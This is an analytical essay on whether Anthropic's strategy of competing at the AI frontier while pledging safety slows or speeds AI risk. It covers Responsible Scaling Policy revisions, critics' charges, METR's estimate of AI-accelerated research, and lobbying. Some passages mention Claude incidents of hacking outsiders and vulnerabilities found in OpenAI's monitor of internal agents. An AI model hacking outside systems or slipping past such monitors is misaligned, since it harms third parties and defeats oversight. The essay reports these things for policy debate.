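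Investors do accept strange terms, which weakens the obvious objection that nobody raises billions by promising to sell the second-best product. OpenAI raised far more while advising its backers to think of their money as something like a donation. So the two accounts can both be true, but only if the investors knew about the restraint. If they didn't, Amodei left one of his audiences with a seriously incomplete picture.

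### The promise to pause

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was a much firmer promise, because Anthropic wrote it down. The first version, from September 2023, sorted models by capability into AI Safety Levels, each with required safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet the safeguards for the next level. This commitment applied whatever its rivals did, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly. A 2024 revision added that Anthropic might also lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection.

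In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, separating what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. It commits to publishing regular risk reports and a roadmap of its safety goals. The strictest safeguards are now mostly industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic still expects to delay a dangerous model while it has a significant lead, but it no longer promises to stop if competitors have caught up.

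Anthropic gave several reasons. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had not passed the rules it had hoped the policy would encourage, and one company could not achieve some of the highest safeguards alone. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone if it stopped training models while competitors went ahead.

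Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the new policy at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, defended it at length. He argued that hard commitments work well when they push a company towards something difficult but achievable, as the old policy did with defences against jailbreaks, the tricks users try to get forbidden answers out of a model. He said the old policy worked badly for the higher levels, where the required safeguards were so far out of reach that staff had a reason to argue about definitions instead of improving what they could.

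That is a real problem with such pledges, because a company that must stop when its model becomes dangerous has a strong motive to conclude that the model isn't dangerous yet. But critics such as Aysja Johnson, who wrote a public reply to Karnofsky, were understandably not persuaded. A promise to pause matters most when a company has the most to lose by pausing, which is when rivals are close behind, and the new policy relaxes the promise in that situation.

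The remaining condition may also rarely apply. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) describes the company's real plan as racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then using its lead to do safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month.

If Amodei is right about the race to the top, dropping a promise does further harm. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own scaling policies soon after Anthropic did, and Anthropic's supporters count this as a success. If Anthropic takes credit for encouraging rivals to make promises, it must also accept that dropping its own is likely to weaken that encouragement.

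### Safety as branding

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They say it is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, although the company warns that people could lose control of such systems or use them to amass power. They also accuse it of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that suited it.

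The signers are an odd mix that includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the mathematician Peter Scholze, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and a former prime minister of Nepal. Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the center's director, Dan Hendrycks: "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything".

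This breadth makes the statement good publicity but weaker evidence that Anthropic speeds up the race. Verdon can hardly object to speed. He and Soares can agree that Anthropic shouldn't gather so much power while presenting itself as the responsible one, but that complaint would stand even if Anthropic had no effect on the pace of AI. Anthropic's responsible image could still affect the pace indirectly, by attracting talented people who would refuse to work on AI capabilities anywhere else.

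The organisers also say that Anthropic pitched recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, which is close to Mowshowitz's reading of the share prospectus. They are right that Anthropic weakened the RSP in February, but it is unfair to say it did so "quietly", since the company published the new text and explained it in the press. "Quietly" better describes an earlier change. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth safety level before it reached the third, but in May 2025 it applied third-level safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having publicly defined the fourth. When a reporter asked, a spokesperson said that a revision from the previous October had replaced the promise.

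The evidence for the lobbying charge is mixed. In 2024 Anthropic asked California to remove parts of the safety bill SB 1047 that would have let the state sue developers over inadequate precautions before any harm occurred. After the legislature amended the bill, Amodei wrote to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed the bill.

Soares also complains about candour. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), posted under the name So8res, he argues that anyone who takes on the responsibility of racing more safely than the competition has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that make it necessary. He doesn't insist that such racing is always wrong, but he thinks Amodei falls short of this duty. He cites a television interview in September in which Amodei changed the subject when Anderson Cooper asked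 whether AI could kill all humans. However, Anthropic did warn investors in writing about existential risk, and Amodei has called for legal limits on his own industry.

Ten days after the statement appeared, a spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic had sought a race to the top on safety and that "we remain true to our vision". This reply restates the strategy but does not address the charges about the RSP or lobbying.

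### The leader as rule-maker

Karpf objects to Amodei's September call for pacing the frontier for a different reason. He grants that Amodei is sincere and probably the least bad of the AI chief executives, but thinks a company that is winning the race should not set the pace for everyone. He writes that Amodei's concern clearly comes second to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

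Embedded evaluators are his main example. Karpf points out that the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that they wouldn't be independent if Anthropic's funders paid them as much as its engineers earn, and that they would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic if they earned a fifth as much. He thinks the arrangement would look more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron, than like banking after 2008.

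Karpf exaggerates when he says that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had already proposed in June that governments be able to block dangerous models. But Karpf also predicted that Anthropic would revise its proposals whenever they got in its way, and a month later he seemed to have an example.

On 16 October *Politico* published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have overridden parts of state law. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

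Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft was a starting point for discussion and that the company would rewrite the passage on state law. He defended requiring the government to persuade a court before blocking a model, since the power to block models is open to abuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted the worry about abuse but wants the government to take the model down first and argue in court afterwards, because a mistake with a frontier model may be irreversible.

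### Nine complaints and nine sacrifices

Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, was not satisfied by Cimino's reply. On 19 October he wrote that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue, and asked what kind of company it really was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sets out the nine items on his list:

1. Anthropic set up a team to design its own chips.
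2. It made deals for $500 billion of computing power.
3. Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks.
4. It spends huge amounts of computing on speeding up AI research.
5. It dropped the unilateral commitments in the RSP.
6. It was the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, with no binding rules on using models internally.
7. It told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from this.
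8. It commented that "you can't do safety from second place" after AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.
9. It circulated the draft bill.

Amodei answered two days later in a long post on X. He wrote that he was a fan of Calvin's work and that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism almost every day. He listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer, and claimed that they far outweighed Calvin's list.

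Several of these actions concerned public policy. Anthropic supported SB 53, California's AI transparency law, when regulation was unpopular, and argued for a stronger version. It also backed export controls on chips, and Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Other actions cost Anthropic business directly. It refused to sell to companies under Chinese control, delayed the general release of its Mythos-class models, and clashed with the Pentagon. It also set strict biological safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that biologists joke about how strict they are and that rivals use them as a selling point against Claude. The remaining two actions were publishing long safety reports and contributing 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

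On Calvin's own items, Amodei said that the chips, the computing deals and the automated research were ordinary business for a company at the frontier and predated his call for pacing. He defended the RSP rewrite and the compliance framework as necessary flexibility. He took responsibility for the letter to Congress, the "second place" remark and the draft bill, and conceded that Anthropic could have handled them better.

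Amodei's answer about ordinary business is a better defence against the charge of hypocrisy than against the charge of speeding up the race. The purchases may well predate the September essay, but they still speed up progress now. If competing at the frontier normally involves spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing and handing research over to AI, then the critics are objecting to Anthropic's normal operations, and its good behaviour elsewhere doesn't change that. His remark about second place also overstates his position, since he accepts that a company that is behind can still have some influence on others.

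The nine sacrifices are good evidence that Anthropic is sincere, since a company that cared only about revenue would not turn away customers or annoy biologists. But the size of a sacrifice is a poor measure of how much safer it makes the world. Neither list includes an estimate of how far Anthropic has moved the frontier, and without one we can't really weigh one list against the other.

Mowshowitz takes a position between the two men. He doesn't think any of Amodei's nine decisions was a cynical scheme, though he believes that in several cases other legitimate considerations left Anthropic little choice. He thinks the company can be the best available alternative and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". For him, which of those matters more depends on how hard the safety problem is. If it mostly requires competent people who care about the outcome, he thinks Anthropic could plausibly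 succeed, though it has some sloppy operations to fix. If it is much harder, he thinks things look grim for everyone, and being more careful than OpenAI would not be enough.

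## Where the two sides part, and the evidence on each point

Two people can accept everything Amodei has admitted and still disagree about Anthropic if they differ on how much haste it adds to the field. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Anthropic's good example multiplies the total risk from AI by 0.8. If the added haste multiplies the risk by 1.3, the product is 1.04, and taking part does harm. If the haste multiplies the risk by only 1.1, the product is 0.88, and taking part helps. The break-even point for haste is 1/0.8, or 1.25.

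Nobody has measured either factor, and multiplying them assumes they are independent, which they may not be. If AI advances faster, rivals have less time to copy a safety practice before they need it, so speeding up AI can also make Anthropic's example less effective. Still, this narrows the dispute to things people can look for: how much Anthropic speeds up other developers, how much safer it makes them, and what it does when safety would cost it money or make it lose its lead.

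### How much speed Anthropic adds

If Anthropic had sold the first Claude in the spring of 2022 instead of keeping it for research, the boom that ChatGPT set off that November might have started about half a year earlier, so the delay plausibly slowed the field a little. But the boom came within months, which suggests that one company's restraint can't delay the field for long when another company is close behind.

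METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is much more detailed, but it measures something else, which is how fast Anthropic's own models are improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staffing and AI use.

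METR's main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI uses to combine many tests into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The figure depends heavily on the method of analysis. Other choices gave METR figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear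 answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions fit its old policy of keeping capabilities research private and may well slow rivals down, but every rival can still learn from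 the published headline that automating research works.

If the estimate is right, Anthropic's researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on training computation and the quality of the algorithms. If each supplied half of the earlier growth, and computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double total growth. Cotra puts this speedup at about 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 for uncertainty.

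Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computation for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range works out at 4 to 9 times the labour, which she raises to very roughly 10 because researchers find the easy improvements first. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. Both numbers are uncertain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, but this is also weak evidence of faster progress, since more code isn't the same as more progress.

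None of this isolates Anthropic's effect on other companies. OpenAI may be getting the same kind of help from its own models, in which case the field would be speeding up even without Anthropic. Anthropic's launches might also have pushed rivals to spend billions more without changing how fast Anthropic improves, and METR's method would not detect that. The 2022 delay doesn't isolate the effect either, because nobody knows how OpenAI and Google would have reacted to an earlier Claude.

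The most useful evidence is probably in rivals' files, which could show whether OpenAI or Google brought forward a release, enlarged a training run or shortened its safety tests after Claude 3, or after Anthropic's first model that could operate a computer. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, but on this point Congress would learn more by subpoenaing Anthropic's competitors.

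### Whether rivals copy its safety practices

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, about three and eight months after Anthropic's RSP. All three link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. This order fits Amodei's account of a race to the top, but it doesn't alone show that either company copied Anthropic.

Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, suggests that the companies may have developed similar frameworks in parallel because they faced similar regulatory pressure. There was such pressure. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the next summit, in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised to have such a framework.

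Both explanations could be partly right, since a government can more easily ask companies to write safety policies when one company already has a detailed one. If rivals followed Anthropic when it made strong promises, some of them should also have loosened their own promises after it rewrote the RSP in February 2026. Their later revisions, and their stated reasons for them, would be better evidence of Anthropic's influence than another comparison of the original documents.

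OpenAI quickly promised to match Anthropic's offer of embedded evaluators, but it seems to have been letting outside evaluators in before Amodei wrote his September essay. METR and Redwood Research carried out a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, which Bot Mutiny also reports, and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored its internal agents on and before 21 July. Amodei's offer may have made OpenAI go further, but OpenAI didn't copy the idea itself from him.

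The value of copying a company's practices depends on how good those practices are, and METR's time at Anthropic is a fair sample of what others would copy. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. But Anthropic alone decided what to redact, and METR acknowledged that criticizing those decisions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Karpf's worry about evaluators who might want to work for the company was evidently realistic, even if METR handled this case properly.

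In December, more companies agreed to outside checks. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

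METR had started work inside Anthropic in August, nearly four months earlier, so Anthropic's supporters can say that the other companies are catching up. But the fact that six companies accepted the same deadline at a meeting with the government is poor evidence that any of them is imitating another. If anything, this supports the other half of Amodei's position, that the more demanding measures need a government to coordinate them.

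Dubach sensibly proposes testing the race to the top by comparing how quickly safety practices and capabilities spread. In May he thought capabilities were spreading faster. The comparison needs care, because a company can publish a framework in a few months without working safeguards. It would be better to record when each company first carried out a practice, whether a government had asked for it, and what reasons the people who adopted it give.

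### Holding back when it costs money

Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in hacking. Constantin reports that in between, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei says that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

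There were also commercial reasons to wait. If criminals had used Mythos to break into companies, it would have been a disaster for Anthropic, which was selling to those companies and would soon be selling shares. Anthropic was also growing faster than it had planned for, and a developer short of computing power loses less by withholding a model. Withholding a model as too dangerous to release is also very good advertising to security customers. These reasons don't make Amodei's explanation false, but they mean the sacrifice was smaller than four months of lost sales.

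More importantly for the argument about racing, the delay applied only to customers. Anthropic could keep using the models itself, and METR's estimate of faster progress covers those same months. Holding back a product protects the public from misuse and gives defenders time to repair their systems, but it does much less to slow the development of the next model.

The dispute with the Pentagon also reached a crisis in February. Dubach reports that the Defense Department tried to renegotiate Anthropic's rules against using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department designated it a "supply-chain risk". On 26 March a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction, which restricts the department while the case continues. She called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" and found that it had violated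 due process.

Standing up to the Pentagon has some commercial value. It appeals to recruits and customers who dislike surveillance, and a company that drops its rules under pressure from one customer can expect others to try the same. Even so, this is better evidence of sincerity than the Mythos delay, because Anthropic could not have known it would win in court, and a label like that can frighten away other customers who do business with the military.

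It is weak evidence about speed, however, because the rules govern what customers do with Claude, not how fast Anthropic improves it. In the same month that the company accepted punishment to keep those rules, it gave up its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic seems firm about how its models are used but much more flexible about how fast it builds them.

An older decision can support either side. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and offered Amodei the job or a merger with Anthropic. He declined both. Dubach reads this as a sign that Amodei meant what he said about safety, because he gave up a lot by declining. But a merger would have left one fewer company in the race.

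The best evidence on pace is Anthropic's decision to put off its next training run by at least six weeks, since that delays the model itself. The 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research is a much smaller step. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if extremely dangerous capabilities were six Claude generations away, these waits would add up to 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After seeing the 14-day figure, he changed the 50 to 85.

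Restraint also depends on a company noticing when its own limits apply. Anthropic's RSP has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarizes it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In October Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks it already had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic may have made an honest mistake about something hard to measure, but competition also gives a company a reason to be slow to recognize that it has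 crossed a threshold.

It would have helped a great deal to know how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had planned to check this, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Outsiders can't say whether the split would have embarrassed the company. Internal forecasts from before each decision would also help, by showing what Anthropic expected to lose. A harder test would be whether Anthropic accepts a delay that hurts it when a rival has drawn level, because the new RSP no longer promises a delay in that situation.

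### Keeping a lead and using it

The 2023 pitch deck predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up in "subsequent cycles". In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. All three companies were already strong in 2023, and no newcomer has overtaken them. The forecast seems right so far about the three as a group, though the cycles it covers have barely begun.

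No company in the group is too far ahead for the others to catch. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place on the same firm's index on 28 October, twelve days before Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

Chinese developers remain behind but are still competitive. In early December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the models whose weights anyone can download, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Constantin notes that in October Anthropic said another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos. Anthropic campaigns for export controls, which gives it an interest in stressing Chinese progress, and it had better models by October. But eight months is a short head start if the lead is meant for making dangerous abilities safe before others have them.

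Rankings also leave out models that companies haven't released. If the strongest of these speed up research as much as METR suspects, a small lead could grow, and the deck's forecast could still come true more strongly than anyone has yet seen. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Comparing when each company first had a given capability internally would show whether the gaps are growing, but only the companies know those dates.

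Leading the field is supposed to bring influence as well as profit. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he was in about as strong a position to persuade his rivals as he could hope for. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, agreed publicly. This is some evidence that others listen to a leader. But agreeing in public required little of them, and Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November.

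Amodei's legal speed limits can't happen without the government, however many chief executives support them, and President Trump rejected the idea. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). His tone softened later, and in early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. But two weeks later he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

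Antitrust law is an obstacle to a private agreement because it restricts deals between competitors to limit what they supply. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

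The legal obstacle is real, and it also obscures how sincere the support for a slowdown is. Altman and Musk can endorse one without deciding how many months they would give up. If regulators said clearly which safety agreements were lawful, the companies would have to make that decision. So far, Anthropic's lead has won public agreement from two rivals, but neither has committed to slowing down.
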